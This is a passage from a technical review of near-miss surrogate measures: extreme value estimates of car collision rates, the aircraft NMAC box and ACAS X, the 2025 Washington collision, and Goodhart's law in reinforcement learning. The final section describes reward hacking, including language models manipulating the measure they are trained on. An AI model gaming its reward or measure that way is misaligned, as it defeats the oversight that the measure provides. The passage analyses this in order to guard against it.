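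Most of the 1,000 most extreme time-to-collision (TTC) readings came from cars travelling below 10 m/s, speeds at which drivers often get close and can stop easily. These readings bunched together, so the fitted curve levelled off before reaching zero. Almost none of the 1,000 most extreme brake threat number (BTN) readings came from speeds that low.

TTC can work for estimating collision rates when speed matters less. Nilsson and colleagues cite Azevedo and Farah's simulator study of overtaking, which included almost 1,300 manoeuvres and nine head-on collisions. The collision rate extrapolated from TTC was close to the actual rate. An overtaking driver needs a certain time to get back into lane, so the same TTC is similarly dangerous from one attempt to the next.

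BTN has its own weakness, because the studies assume the same maximum braking everywhere. If a slippery road limited braking to 5 m/s², a collision would become unavoidable at a recorded BTN of 0.51, and extrapolating to a BTN of 1 would miss it.

### How far the crash statistics support the estimates

Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson (2017), in *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, call their estimates reasonable in relation to crash statistics. Their benchmark of one rear-end collision per 3.85 million km falls within the confidence interval for every BTN cut-off they tried. But the comparison was easy to pass, since estimates of one collision per 1.5 million km and one per more than 10 billion km both passed, despite differing by a factor of over 6,000.

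The benchmark distance also appears to be twice as long as it should be. In 2014, vehicles in Germany drove about 740 billion km and had 2.4 million accidents. About 16 percent of these were rear-end collisions, or one per 1.93 million km. Nilsson and colleagues doubled this distance, reasoning that the test car would be at fault in only half of its rear-end collisions. However, the 740 billion km already include the driving of both vehicles, and a typical rear-end collision has one striking vehicle, so the doubling is unnecessary.

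With a benchmark of 1.93 million km, the three looser cut-offs still pass, but the cut-off of 0.351 fails because its lower limit, 2.8 million km, is above the benchmark. Rested, trained test drivers may crash less often than average, as the researchers suggest, or the extrapolation may be wrong. We can't tell which by comparing the estimates with the average German driver.

The changing estimates cast doubt on the method's assumption of a stable process. The estimated collision rate was above average when based on moderate events but very low when based on the most extreme ones, and several of the highest readings clustered around a BTN of 0.55. Nilsson and colleagues think drivers may behave differently once a situation becomes serious. If so, the mild events, which supply most of the data, partly reflect a different process from the one that leads to crashes. The researchers expect this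 difference to be smaller in automated vehicles, but they had no data from such vehicles to test this.

EVT is appealing because it needs little driving. With a BTN cut-off of 0.337, it showed with 95 percent confidence that the cars would drive at least 3.74 million km per collision. Showing the same by counting collisions would take 11.2 million km without one, 45 times as much driving as EVT needed. But the confidence interval doesn't include uncertainty about where to set the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.26, the lower bound for the same cars was only 0.83 million km per collision.

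A harder test is to compare the estimate with collisions in the same data. Nilsson and colleagues describe such a test by Jonasson and Rootzén, who used time to collision from the 100-Car study. That study had 384 rear-end near misses and 14 collisions. The extrapolated collision rate was 175 times too low. Poor radar data had left only 29 usable near misses, and most of the collisions happened in slow traffic while the near misses came from free-flowing traffic. The result therefore shows how wrong an estimate can be when its assumptions fail, not that extreme value theory fails in general.

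### Volvo's framework and a fleet monitor

Volvo engineers have since tried to choose the cut-off more systematically. In *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis*, Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues (2026) fit EVT to BTN readings from Volvo cars and choose the cut-off by optimising several criteria at once. They estimate a mean time between failures, with a confidence interval, and present it as a basis for deciding whether to release automated driving and driver-assistance systems.

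Choosing the cut-off automatically makes the choice easier to repeat and harder for a company to bias towards the result it wants, but it does not make the extrapolation correct. In the 250,000 km test, three automatic procedures chose almost exactly the same cut-off for time to collision (TTC), and all three led to the prediction that no collision would ever happen. An automatic procedure can find where a curve fits the recorded events well, but those events do not include the collisions that the curve has to predict.

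EVT could also help after release. *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Åsljung, 2022) describes a monitor that re-estimates the collision rate as a fleet drives and halts operation if the rate appears too high. In simulation, it stopped unsafe software much sooner than a monitor that waited for collisions. A false alarm from the monitor costs money, which is less serious than the deaths that can result from wrongly judging software safe before release. The results still depended on how the measure was defined. In simulated cut-ins, a version of BTN calculated afterwards from the vehicles' actual motion gave a quarter as many failures as the usual version, which uses predicted motion.

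### Models fitted to Waymo's sensor data

Traffic is rarely stable, so some researchers let the curve change with conditions. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (Anis, Li and colleagues, 2024) does this using recordings from Waymo's cars at six sites in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. The recordings include the human-driven vehicles nearby, so the results describe traffic at the sites, not the safety of Waymo's software. The researchers calculated a two-dimensional TTC for pairs of vehicles in 20-second clips and kept the lowest value for each pair that came within 3 seconds of colliding. This gave them 45 to 108 values per site, to which they fitted a GEV distribution.

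Their models are Bayesian and hierarchical: each site has its own parameters, which are estimated partly from data on other sites in the same city. In the most flexible version, the location and scale of the curve also depend on the vehicles' speeds and accelerations. The researchers compared models by the deviance information criterion, which measures fit to the data with a penalty for complexity. They also checked whether data simulated from each model resembled the recorded near misses. The most flexible version scored best in all three cities, improving the criterion by 6 to 11 percent.

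Neither check uses crash records, and in the Phoenix results the model that best fit the near misses gave a less believable collision rate than the simplest model. In the simplest model, the shape is −0.55, and the published parameters imply that about 0.05 percent of the pairs would collide. In the best-fitting model, the shape is close to zero. At average speeds and accelerations, which zero appears to represent in the fitted values, its parameters imply a collision chance of about 7 percent, or roughly eight collisions among the 106 pairs. None of those pairs came closer than 0.1 seconds.

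Part of the problem may be that Anis and colleagues treated each vehicle as a circle, which can make cars passing safely side by side appear to be on course to touch. *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (Anis, Zhou and Lord, 2025) replaces the circles with rectangles and adds near misses with kerbs and medians, using recordings from 28 sites along a boulevard in Miami. It reports scores of 0.75 to 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But it defines "crash-occurrence risk" as the probability that TTC falls below a set threshold, so a model can predict these close approaches well and still give the wrong number of collisions.

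### Producing the crashes in simulation

Simulation avoids extrapolating to contact, because simulated cars can actually collide. The difficulty is that a good system crashes so rarely that most runs reveal nothing. Åsljung's 2022 thesis uses near-miss measures to guide the search, in a method called subset simulation. The computer runs a set of random scenarios, keeps the fraction that came closest to a collision, generates variations of those, and repeats the process until many of the runs end in a crash. If $F_i$ is the set of scenarios that reach stage $i$, with every scenario included in $F_0$, the probability of a collision is

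$$P(\text{collision}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(F_i \mid F_{i-1}).$$

For example, if four stages each keep the closest tenth of runs and a fifth of the final runs crash, the estimated crash probability is $0.1^4 \times 0.2$, or 2 in 100,000. With 1,000 scenarios at each stage, this takes fewer than 5,000 runs. Random sampling would need about 5 million runs to produce 100 crashes.

Åsljung tried several measures on an adaptive cruise control system facing simulated cut-ins. All led to estimates fairly close to the simulator's true failure rate, and those based on an unavoidable collision did slightly better. The choice of measure matters less here than in EVT because the search uses only the order in which a measure ranks scenarios, and a measure with a distorted scale can still rank them well.

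The accuracy of the estimate depends on how realistic the simulated traffic is. Developers can train simulated road users on recordings of real ones, which makes ordinary driving look realistic, but those recordings contain very few crashes. When two simulated drivers trained this way collide, the model controlling them is extrapolating from ordinary driving and near misses, much as a curve fitted with extreme value theory (EVT) does, but its assumptions are harder to inspect. For example, simulated drivers may never fall asleep, or may crash in ways that no person would.

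Simulated crash rates need to be compared with real ones, but a match is little evidence that the simulator is accurate if developers adjusted the simulated drivers until the rates agreed. Developers should tune the simulator on one set of roads and predict crashes on another. The types of crash should match as well as the total, because a simulator that produces too many sideswipes and too few rear-end collisions can still get the total right.

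### Crashes in which nobody brakes

The most serious objection to EVT is that crashes without evasive action belong to a different population from near misses. In the 100-Car study, drivers reacted in only 5 of 14 collisions with a vehicle ahead.

Every rear-end collision passes through the near-miss range before contact, so a sleeping driver's TTC would drop below 1.5 seconds and the event would enter the data. But this helps estimate the collision rate only if such events happen during the recording. If they are rare and nearly always end in a crash, a collision-free record will contain almost none of them, and the drivers who did brake provide no information about how often others fall asleep.

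In the worked example with a shape of −0.2, the curve predicts one collision every 51,000 hours. Suppose drivers also fail to react at all once every 20,000 hours, and hit something each time. The true rate is then one collision every 14,400 hours, and the extrapolation misses 72 percent of collisions. Yet the 10,000-hour record has a 61 percent chance of containing none of these failures.

The objection is weaker for drivers who react late, because delays vary continuously and a slightly longer one can turn a near miss into a crash. The objection also explains little of the 175-fold error in the 100-Car data. An extrapolation that correctly predicted the 5 collisions in which drivers reacted but missed the other 9 would have been too low by a factor of only 2.8. Most of the error must have come from the measure, the data or the mix of traffic.

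The best answer is to limit the claim to causes that show up in the measure, such as small safety margins, inattention or late detection of an object. Nilsson and colleagues accept this limit on EVT, which would probably miss collisions caused by a driver's heart attack or by the failure of a computer in a car with a backup. Engineers can test many component failures separately and add their rates to the EVT estimate. This is easier for an automated car than for a person, but it works only for failures that somebody has thought of. A failure to detect a certain kind of obstacle produces no near-miss reading and may not be on anyone's list of faults.

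### What a valid check requires

A valid check would compare predicted and actual collisions in the same fleet, on the same kinds of road and with the same software. National averages are a poor substitute because they mix good and bad drivers. Analysts should choose the measure, the cut-off and the type of collision before they see the crash data, since otherwise they can pick whichever cut-off makes the prediction match. They should also count collisions that had no recorded near miss before them.

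The check can reveal an error only if there are enough collisions. With ten, the 95 percent interval for the true rate runs from about half to nearly twice the observed rate, which would expose a 175-fold error but not a 30 percent one. At the corrected German rate, ten rear-end collisions would take about 19 million km of driving, nearly 80 times the distance in Åsljung's test. Even if Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles only a tenth as often as German drivers do, they would have had more than 20 such collisions in their 437 million km. Splitting those collisions by software version would leave few for each version.

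As a first, partial check, smaller fleets can set aside the most severe near misses, fit the curve to the rest and see whether it predicts how many were set aside. With ten times as much data, the worked example would have about 113 events below half a second at a shape of −0.1 but only 40 at −0.25, a difference that is easy to detect. A curve that fails this check should not be used to predict collisions. Even if it passes, only collisions can confirm that it holds between the most severe near misses and contact.

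A developer who wants to use EVT on new software needs the check to succeed across several past updates. An update can change how a car behaves in emergencies while leaving its mild near misses almost unchanged, and the curve is fitted mostly to those mild events.

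## The near-miss box in aircraft collision avoidance

The aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X is the clearest case of a safety system optimised against a near-miss threshold. The threshold is the near mid-air collision (NMAC), in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Real collisions are too rare for the designers to have tuned ACAS X on them. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025) puts the rate for jet airliners at about one collision per 650 million flight hours, or one every nine years at 75 million flight hours a year.

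A simulator can produce any number of collisions, but it needs the shape and orientation of both aircraft to detect them. It can treat each aircraft as a point when counting near mid-air collisions (NMACs).

### Where the box came from

*Remote ID for separation provision and multi-agent navigation* (Vinogradov, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) traces both dimensions to a 1969 Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) study of about 4,500 near misses that pilots had reported in 1968. The distances were the pilots' own estimates, which would not meet modern standards of data quality.

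*A Quantitatively Derived NMAC Analog for Smaller Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, by Weinert, Alvarez and colleagues, gives a more detailed history. It attributes only the 500 feet to that group, which set no separate vertical limit. In 1979 an FAA task force used 100 feet for "critical" cases, in which chance and not the pilot had prevented a collision. The present box, which is strictly a cylinder, dates from a 1983 safety study of TCAS, the rule-based system that ACAS X is replacing. Engineers who worked on TCAS recalled that aircraft size was a main consideration and rounding in altimeter readings a minor one. Weinert and colleagues found no technical justification for making the horizontal limit five times the vertical one.

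The box was therefore never a measured boundary between safe and dangerous passes. Its value as a surrogate depends on how often aircraft inside it collide.

### How ACAS X is computed

TCAS projects both aircraft forward in straight lines and applies a long list of if-then rules. Engineers found the system hard to improve because a small change to one rule could affect collision risk and alert rates in ways they could not foresee. For ACAS X, they specified what the system should avoid and used a computer to work out when it should alert.

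For vertical advisories, the computer represents each situation by the two aircraft's relative altitude and vertical speeds, the previous advisory, and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. A probabilistic model, in which the other aircraft accelerates at random and the pilot responds after a random delay, gives the chance of each possible next situation. The designers assign a large penalty to a collision state and smaller penalties to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory.

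The computer starts at the moment when horizontal separation runs out and works backwards. If $c(s,a)$ is the immediate cost of advisory $a$ in situation $s$, the total expected cost is

$$C(s,a) = c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\min_{a'} C(s',a').$$

The last term uses costs that the computer has already calculated for one step later. This method, called dynamic programming, fills in the table that ACAS X uses in flight. Because its sensors are imperfect, the system averages each advisory's cost over several possible situations and picks the advisory with the lowest average.

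Suppose an NMAC carries a penalty of 1 and an alert a penalty of 0.01. If an alert now would cut the chance of an NMAC from 0.5 to 0.1 percent, it would reduce the expected penalty from an NMAC by only 0.004, so the system issues no alert. If the chances rise to 5 and 1 percent, the reduction is 0.04 and the system issues the alert. The same arithmetic explains a strange feature of the table that Katz and colleagues describe, in which the best action is no advisory when a collision is imminent and no manoeuvre can prevent it. An alert would then add its own penalty without reducing the chance of a collision.

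The results depend on the penalties, which the designers set by trial and error. Over 15 months they alternated between simulating encounters and adjusting the system, aiming for few NMACs and few unnecessary alerts. The encounters came from statistical models fitted to nine months of radar tracks across much of the continental United States.

### The risk ratio and real collisions

The usual safety score is the risk ratio, which Stroeve's *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems* defines as the probability of an NMAC with the system divided by the probability without it, so lower is better. Katz and colleagues cite estimates that TCAS cuts risk by a factor of about 8 (a risk ratio of 0.125) when one aircraft has it, and about 62 (a risk ratio of 0.016) when both have it and both pilots respond.

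A NASA appendix, *NAS-wide Encounter Rate Evaluation using Historical Radar Data*, defines the risk ratio by actual collisions instead. The two versions are related by

$$R_{\text{collision}} = R_{\text{NMAC}} \times \frac{p_1}{p_0},$$

where $p_0$ is the probability that an NMAC is also a collision without the system, and $p_1$ is the same probability with it. This is aviation's form of the crash-to-near-miss ratio. The two risk ratios agree only if avoidance leaves that probability unchanged.

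Aviation has traditionally assumed that at most one near mid-air collision (NMAC) in ten is an actual collision, and Katz and colleagues put the probability that an NMAC is a collision below 0.1. *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (Underhill, Maki and colleagues, 2023) uses 0.025 for two crewed aircraft.

Simple geometry gives a similar figure. Suppose two aircraft, each 20 feet tall with a 60-foot wingspan, collide if they pass within 60 feet horizontally and 20 feet vertically. If their miss distances are spread evenly through the box, the probability of a collision is $60/500 \times 20/100 = 0.024$. Without a system, 24 out of 1,000 NMACs would be collisions. A system with an NMAC risk ratio of 0.2 would leave 200 NMACs and, if the probability stayed the same, about five collisions.

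### What happens inside the box

The probability can change, because the system's purpose is to change how far apart aircraft pass. The table shows three invented systems that each leave 200 NMACs. They change only vertical distances, so 12 percent of the passes within 20 feet vertically are still collisions.

| Remaining NMACs | Within 20 ft vertically | 20–60 ft | 60–100 ft | Collisions | NMAC risk ratio | Collision risk ratio |
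|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system | 200 | 400 | 400 | 24 | – | – |
| Spread evenly | 40 | 80 | 80 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Mostly near the edge | 10 | 40 | 150 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Mostly near the centre | 100 | 60 | 40 | 12 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The "edge" pattern would arise if the system nearly always pushed aircraft apart but sometimes not quite far enough. The "centre" pattern would arise if it mainly fixed the easy cases, by turning a 90-foot miss into a 110-foot one. The two patterns have the same NMAC score, but the centre pattern has ten times as many collisions.

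This error matters less when the risk ratio is very low. In this geometry, $p_1$ can't exceed 0.12, which is five times $p_0$. A system with a risk ratio of 0.2 might therefore prevent no collisions, but a system with a ratio of 0.016, the figure for two aircraft with TCAS, would still cut them at least twelvefold.

There is some evidence that real systems do more than move aircraft just outside the box. Stroeve simulated encounters with sensor errors and examined those in which at least one run ended in an NMAC. The vertical miss distances fell into two clusters, one below 200 feet and the other near 1,000 feet for TCAS and 1,300 feet for ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for airliners. When the systems worked, they usually left a wide margin. However, the clusters do not show how close the failures came to the centre of the box, and $p_1$ depends on that distance.

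The system itself may cause some of those failures. Underhill and colleagues distinguish "unresolved" NMACs, which would have happened anyway, from "induced" ones, which the avoiding manoeuvres created. An aircraft that climbs through another's altitude may pass much closer to it than one that climbs a little too slowly, so there is no reason to expect both groups to have the same collision probability.

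Analysts often use $p_0$ for both cases. In *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing*, Chen, Evans and colleagues (2023) trained a controller by reinforcement learning to keep air taxis apart. To estimate collisions, they multiplied the controller's NMACs by 0.005, a risk ratio for ACAS X, and again by 0.005, the probability that an NMAC is a collision, which gives one collision per 40,000 NMACs. The second figure came from simulations in which nothing intervened, so the estimate assumes that neither the learned controller nor ACAS X would change how aircraft pass inside the box.

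Even without avoidance, the probability that an NMAC is also a collision depends on the traffic. Chen and colleagues counted a pass within 150 metres as an NMAC and one within 10 metres as a collision, with all aircraft at the same altitude. If the miss distances had been evenly spread, the probability would have been 0.067, thirteen times what they found.

Weinert and colleagues suggest that future work could remedy this by calculating the collision probability both with and without avoidance, using three-dimensional models of the aircraft. The computation should be manageable, since the detailed models are needed only for the few simulated encounters that end inside the box.

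### A smaller box for drones

The box is too large for small drones. If two drones with 10-foot wingspans, each 3 feet tall, pass 400 feet apart at the same altitude, the encounter still counts as an NMAC. By the same geometry as before, the probability that an NMAC between them is a collision is $10/500 \times 3/100 = 0.0006$, a fortieth of the figure for the crewed aircraft. Vinogradov and colleagues warn that using the box for such drones overstates the danger and therefore understates how many can share the airspace.

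Weinert and colleagues used the traditional one-in-ten figure to derive a smaller box for drones, the smallest in which no more than about 10 percent of events would be collisions if nobody took avoiding action. They considered drones with wingspans of up to 25 feet, so the box had to be at least 50 feet wide to fit two of the largest side by side. They set the minimum height at 15 feet to allow for the drones' height and for banking. They then sampled wingspans, heights and miss distances, and found a collision probability of about 10 percent in a box 50 feet wide and 15 feet high, assuming that most drones are small. If most were large, the box would have to grow to 50 by 20 feet or 75 by 15.

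Of about 300,000 simulated encounters between drones, 77 percent were NMACs by the old definition and 9 percent by the new one. The one-in-ten target is a convention, and Weinert and colleagues say the true figure for crewed aircraft is probably lower. A lower target would need a larger box.

They also left position errors out of the definition. Vinogradov and colleagues would include them, along with the distance a drone covers between position reports. They list GPS errors of up to 30 metres in the worst case of normal operation, about twice the width of the 50-foot box. A box based on the aircraft's size alone suits a simulator, where the true positions are known. A drone in flight has to act on positions that may be wrong, so a definition that includes the errors suits it better.

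An ASTM standard requires an NMAC risk ratio of 0.30 when a drone meets a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position. Underhill and colleagues tested whether that was strict enough by simulating pairs of crewed aircraft whose pilots looked out for each other. They then converted the NMAC results for both kinds of encounter into collisions.

| Encounter | NMAC risk ratio | Probability that an NMAC is a collision | Collisions per 10,000 encounters that would otherwise be NMACs |
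|---|---|---|---|
| Drone and crewed aircraft, at the standard's limit | 0.30 | 0.0006 to 0.001 | 1.8 to 3 |
| Two crewed aircraft, pilots looking out | 0.004 to 0.24 | 0.025 | 1 to 60 |

Underhill and colleagues conclude that drones meeting the standard would be at least as safe as crewed aircraft are with each other. The drones do two to three times worse than the best end of the crewed range, but Underhill and colleagues discount that end because their simulation overstates how well human pilots perform. It gives pilots perfect information about the other aircraft's position and speed once they have seen it.

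The standard allows a higher NMAC risk ratio than the worst crewed result. Drones do well in the comparison because they are small, not because they avoid other aircraft better. The conclusion therefore depends on the low collision probability, which again comes from encounters without avoidance. The conclusion has some margin, because that probability would have to rise about twentyfold before drones matched the worst crewed figure.

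### Sensor errors and slow pilots

A risk ratio can also be wrong because the simulation miscounts NMACs. Analysts usually simulate each encounter once with perfect sensors, then add a random altimeter error to the final vertical distance. Stroeve, of the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, included the errors in the simulation itself, where they can change the advice pilots receive.

In one encounter, two aircraft were flying level, one 84 feet above the other. With perfect sensors, TCAS sent the upper one up and the lower one down, and they passed 684 feet apart. With altimeter errors, it sometimes did the reverse, so the aircraft crossed altitudes and passed 516 feet apart. Adding altimeter error only at the end can't reproduce this reversal.

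Stroeve compared the two methods on four sets of 50,000 encounters. The table shows how much higher the NMAC probability was when the simulation included the errors.

| Encounters | TCAS | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Straight paths | 0% | 0% |
| Horizontal turns | 5.6% | 63% |
| Changes in vertical speed | 8.0% | 20% |
| Both | 5.8% | 10% |

ACAS Xa was the better system in most of these encounters when sensors were perfect and pilots responded as expected, so its larger percentages apply to smaller numbers. But the usual method overstated its performance more. Stroeve suggests this may be because its designers tuned it in simulations that used the same method, and so fitted it too closely to that method's assumptions. Stroeve did not test this explanation, and the encounters were not weighted by how often they occur in real traffic. Still, the possibility is a good reason for regulators to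 test an optimised system with models that its designers did not use.

Pilots' responses mattered more than sensors, and much more than the choice between TCAS and ACAS Xa. The standard assumption is that a pilot responds to the first advisory after five seconds. In one simulated encounter, two aircraft passed 659 feet apart when both pilots did so and 450 feet apart when one ignored the advisory. When that pilot responded slowly instead, an NMAC occurred because the other aircraft had already reversed direction to compensate. Pilots' responses also contributed to a real collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, when one crew followed an air traffic controller's instructions, which contradicted TCAS.

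### The 2025 Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. Records of earlier close encounters between helicopters and airplanes had already shown danger there. The final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), gives these counts from two data systems:

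| Period | Separation | Encounters |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 to December 2024 | Under 1 nautical mile laterally and 400 ft vertically | 15,214 |
| October 2021 to December 2024 | Under 600 ft laterally and 400 ft vertically | 210 |
| October 2021 to December 2024 | Under 1,500 ft laterally and 200 ft vertically | 85 |
| January 2018 to February 2025 | Within 1,000 ft | 4,067 |
| January 2018 to February 2025 | Within 500 ft | 348 |

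The first three rows come from 944,179 commercial flights into and out of the airport. The last two cover airplanes and helicopters on two of the area's helicopter routes. None of the rows uses the NMAC box. In the board presentation *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Price (2026) noted that close encounters had no standard definition, that estimates conflicted, and that the organisations involved had limited awareness of the data.

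One measure made the airport look safer than average. TCAS issued 13.9 manoeuvre advisories per 10,000 flights near it, compared with 21.7 nationwide, which placed it 114th of 257 airports. But TCAS does not issue these advisories below about 900 feet, so the measure could not include the encounters closest to the runways. Katz and colleagues say that TCAS performed as intended in the accident. Even a good risk ratio does not describe protection where TCAS does not issue advisories by design.

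The counts can't be used to forecast collisions. One collision against 348 encounters within 500 feet is statistically consistent with a rate anywhere from one collision per 60 such encounters to one per 14,000. That range is also biased, because people examined this airport's records so closely only after the collision. The FAA would need the same measure at other airports to learn whether the counts were unusual.

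The problem was visible without a forecast. A helicopter at its permitted 200 feet over the river's eastern shore would pass only about 75 feet below an airplane on the normal approach to runway 33, so two crews following the charts exactly could have been inside the NMAC box. Helicopters also exceeded the altitude limit at least once on 260 of 523 flights along the stretch of the route that included the collision site.

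FLYING's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision* quotes the NTSB's probable-cause finding, which includes the FAA's failure to "regularly review and evaluate helicopter routes and available data". The FAA removed that stretch of the route from its charts six weeks after the collision.

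## Training systems on near-miss measures

In the invented aircraft example, systems with equal near-miss scores differed tenfold in the number of collisions. Developers of driving software run a similar risk when they include a near-miss measure in training, because a change that improves only the score earns the same reward as one that prevents collisions. Salah and colleagues describe a loop in which a controller's actions change the traffic that the sensors measure next, so a relationship found in old recordings may no longer hold.

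This problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four forms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Regressional Goodhart comes from ordinary error in the measure. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a driving system and keeps the one with the best near-miss record. If true safety and measurement error vary equally among the versions, the chosen version will on average score 2.6 standard deviations of true safety better than the mean but be only 1.3 better. This happens with every inexact measure. The chosen version is still safer than average, so the result is disappointing but not harmful.

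Selecting the system with the fewest near misses can do harm if the measure's errors are occasionally huge. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when the error has a heavier tail than the goal, the measure and the goal can be negatively correlated among the top scorers. For example, each version of a system might have a 1 percent chance of a fault that stops it registering pedestrians at night, which also makes it record far fewer near misses than any sound version. The chance that the best scorer has the fault is 63 percent among 100 versions and 99 percent among 500, so searching more versions makes the outcome worse.

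Extremal Goodhart happens when optimisation pushes a system outside the range in which anyone observed the relationship between the measure and the outcome. In recorded motorway driving, cars travelling slightly below the speed limit might have fewer near misses and fewer crashes. A system rewarded for a high time to collision (TTC) might then settle at 60 km/h where the limit is 110. It would rarely close in on the vehicle ahead, but traffic behind it would be travelling 50 km/h faster, a situation almost absent from the recordings.

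In the causal form, the developer changes the measure without changing what made it informative. As with the app that penalised hard braking, limiting how hard a car can brake eliminates hard-braking events, but the car detects hazards no earlier and takes longer to stop. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a teacher changing students' grades.

Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone with different goals from those who set a measure exploits it. Suppose a city licenses robotaxi fleets by near misses per mile, and an operator has 1,000 near misses in a million miles. The operator could add a million miles on empty roads at night, with 100 more near misses, and cut its rate by 45 percent without changing the software. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models, uses the term for a model that manipulates the measure it is trained on, and describes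 the models it tested as too weak to do so. A driving system can cause harm without that ability, because the other three forms of Goodhart's law don't require an adversary.

If the measure improves and harm actually rises, the result may be the surrogate paradox.

### What reinforcement learning research has found

In reinforcement learning, software tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. The behaviour it learns is called a policy. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues tested how often optimising an imperfect reward eventually reduces the true reward. They built small artificial worlds, such as grids and trees, and optimised policies for proxy rewards that differed from the true reward by varying amounts. In 19.3 percent of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell.

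Karwowski and colleagues explain geometrically why training on a proxy can first raise the true reward and then lower it. Each policy is a point whose coordinates give how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward corresponds to a direction. Training moves the point in the proxy's direction. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's, both rewards rise at first. When the point reaches a face, it has to slide along that face, and moving in this new direction may lower the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping early that provably prevents this fall. But the rule requires an upper bound on the angle between the two rewards, which a developer without crash data would have to guess.

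Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, ask what a known correlation can guarantee. They start from a reference policy, which could be the previous software version, and assume that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of $r$ in the situations it encounters. Reward hacking means that the trained policy earns less true reward than the reference policy. If both rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, then

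$$\text{gain in true reward} \;\ge\; r\,p - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - p^2}.$$

Here $p$ is the trained policy's average proxy reward, and $\chi^2$ measures how much the policy's mix of situations and actions differs from the reference policy's. Rearranging the formula shows that it guarantees an improvement only if $p^2 > (1-r^2)\,\chi^2$.

With $r = 0.8$ and $p = 1$, the guarantee holds while $\chi^2$ is below 2.8. $\chi^2$ can go well above that if the trained policy enters rare situations more often than the reference policy does. If a type of close encounter takes up 0.1 percent of the reference policy's driving and 10 percent of the trained policy's, $\chi^2$ rises to about 9.8, and $p$ would have to be at least 1.9 for the guarantee to hold. If the trained policy enters situations that the reference policy never did, the theorem gives no guarantee.

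Near misses do poorly on this test because crashes are so rare. In the earlier software example, where one near miss in 100 became a crash, $R^2_{\text{indiv}}$ was 0.01, so $r$ is only 0.1. An improvement is then guaranteed only if $\chi^2$ is at most 1 percent above $p^2$. Since $\chi^2$ is never less than $p^2$, almost no policy would qualify.

This is a worst-case bound, so failing to meet it does not mean that training will cause harm. Developers also know facts beyond the correlation, such as that a collision requires the gap to reach zero. One version of Liu and colleagues' method uses such knowledge by assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. Both versions train the policy against the worst true reward consistent with the correlation. In five test environments, they had better worst-case results than a 2025 method by Laidlaw and colleagues that penalises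 departures from the reference policy.

Keeping a driving system close to the reference policy can limit how much safer it becomes, because a much safer system may have to behave quite differently from the old one.

### Near-miss terms in rewards and limits

Collisions are too rare to teach a driving policy much, even in simulation, so developers often add a penalty for near misses. A simple reward for each moment of driving is

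$$R = \text{progress} - w_c \times \text{collision} - w_n \times \text{near miss},$$

where each event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, and the weights $w_c$ and $w_n$ set the penalties.

The weights in the reward determine how many near misses offset one collision. With a penalty of 100 for a collision and 1 for a near miss, a policy that prevents 200 near misses but causes two more collisions earns the same reward as before. If it prevents 300 near misses and causes the same two collisions, its reward rises, and training will reinforce that behavior. Raising the collision penalty means that more near misses must be prevented to offset each collision, but it also makes much of the reward depend on events that seldom occur in training.

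A TTC penalty can also teach tailgating, since TTC ignores the gap between cars moving at the same speed. Adding a headway penalty would fix this fault. TTC is also undefined when a car approaches a blind corner on an empty road, so the TTC penalty doesn't teach it to slow down there. By contrast, the driver model of Al-Haideri and colleagues assumes that people keep some baseline caution even when no other road user is near.

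Developers can use a near-miss measure to speed up learning without making it a goal. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding a term of the form

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward does not change which policy is best. Here $\Phi$ scores the safety of a situation, $s$ and $s'$ are the situations before and after an action, and $\gamma$ is the discount applied to future rewards. If $\Phi$ falls with TTC, a car loses reward as it gets close to another vehicle and regains nearly all of it when the encounter ends safely. The term gives early feedback, but the policy gains nothing in the long run by avoiding harmless near misses. The other rewards must then represent collisions correctly, and the simulator must produce them realistically.

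Constrained reinforcement learning replaces the near-miss penalty with a limit. If $r_t$ is the reward at time $t$ for everything except near misses, and $c_t$ is 1 when a near miss occurs and 0 otherwise, the aim is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right] \le d,$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $d$ is the permitted near-miss cost. A common method attaches a penalty weight $\lambda$ to near misses, raises it while the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise.

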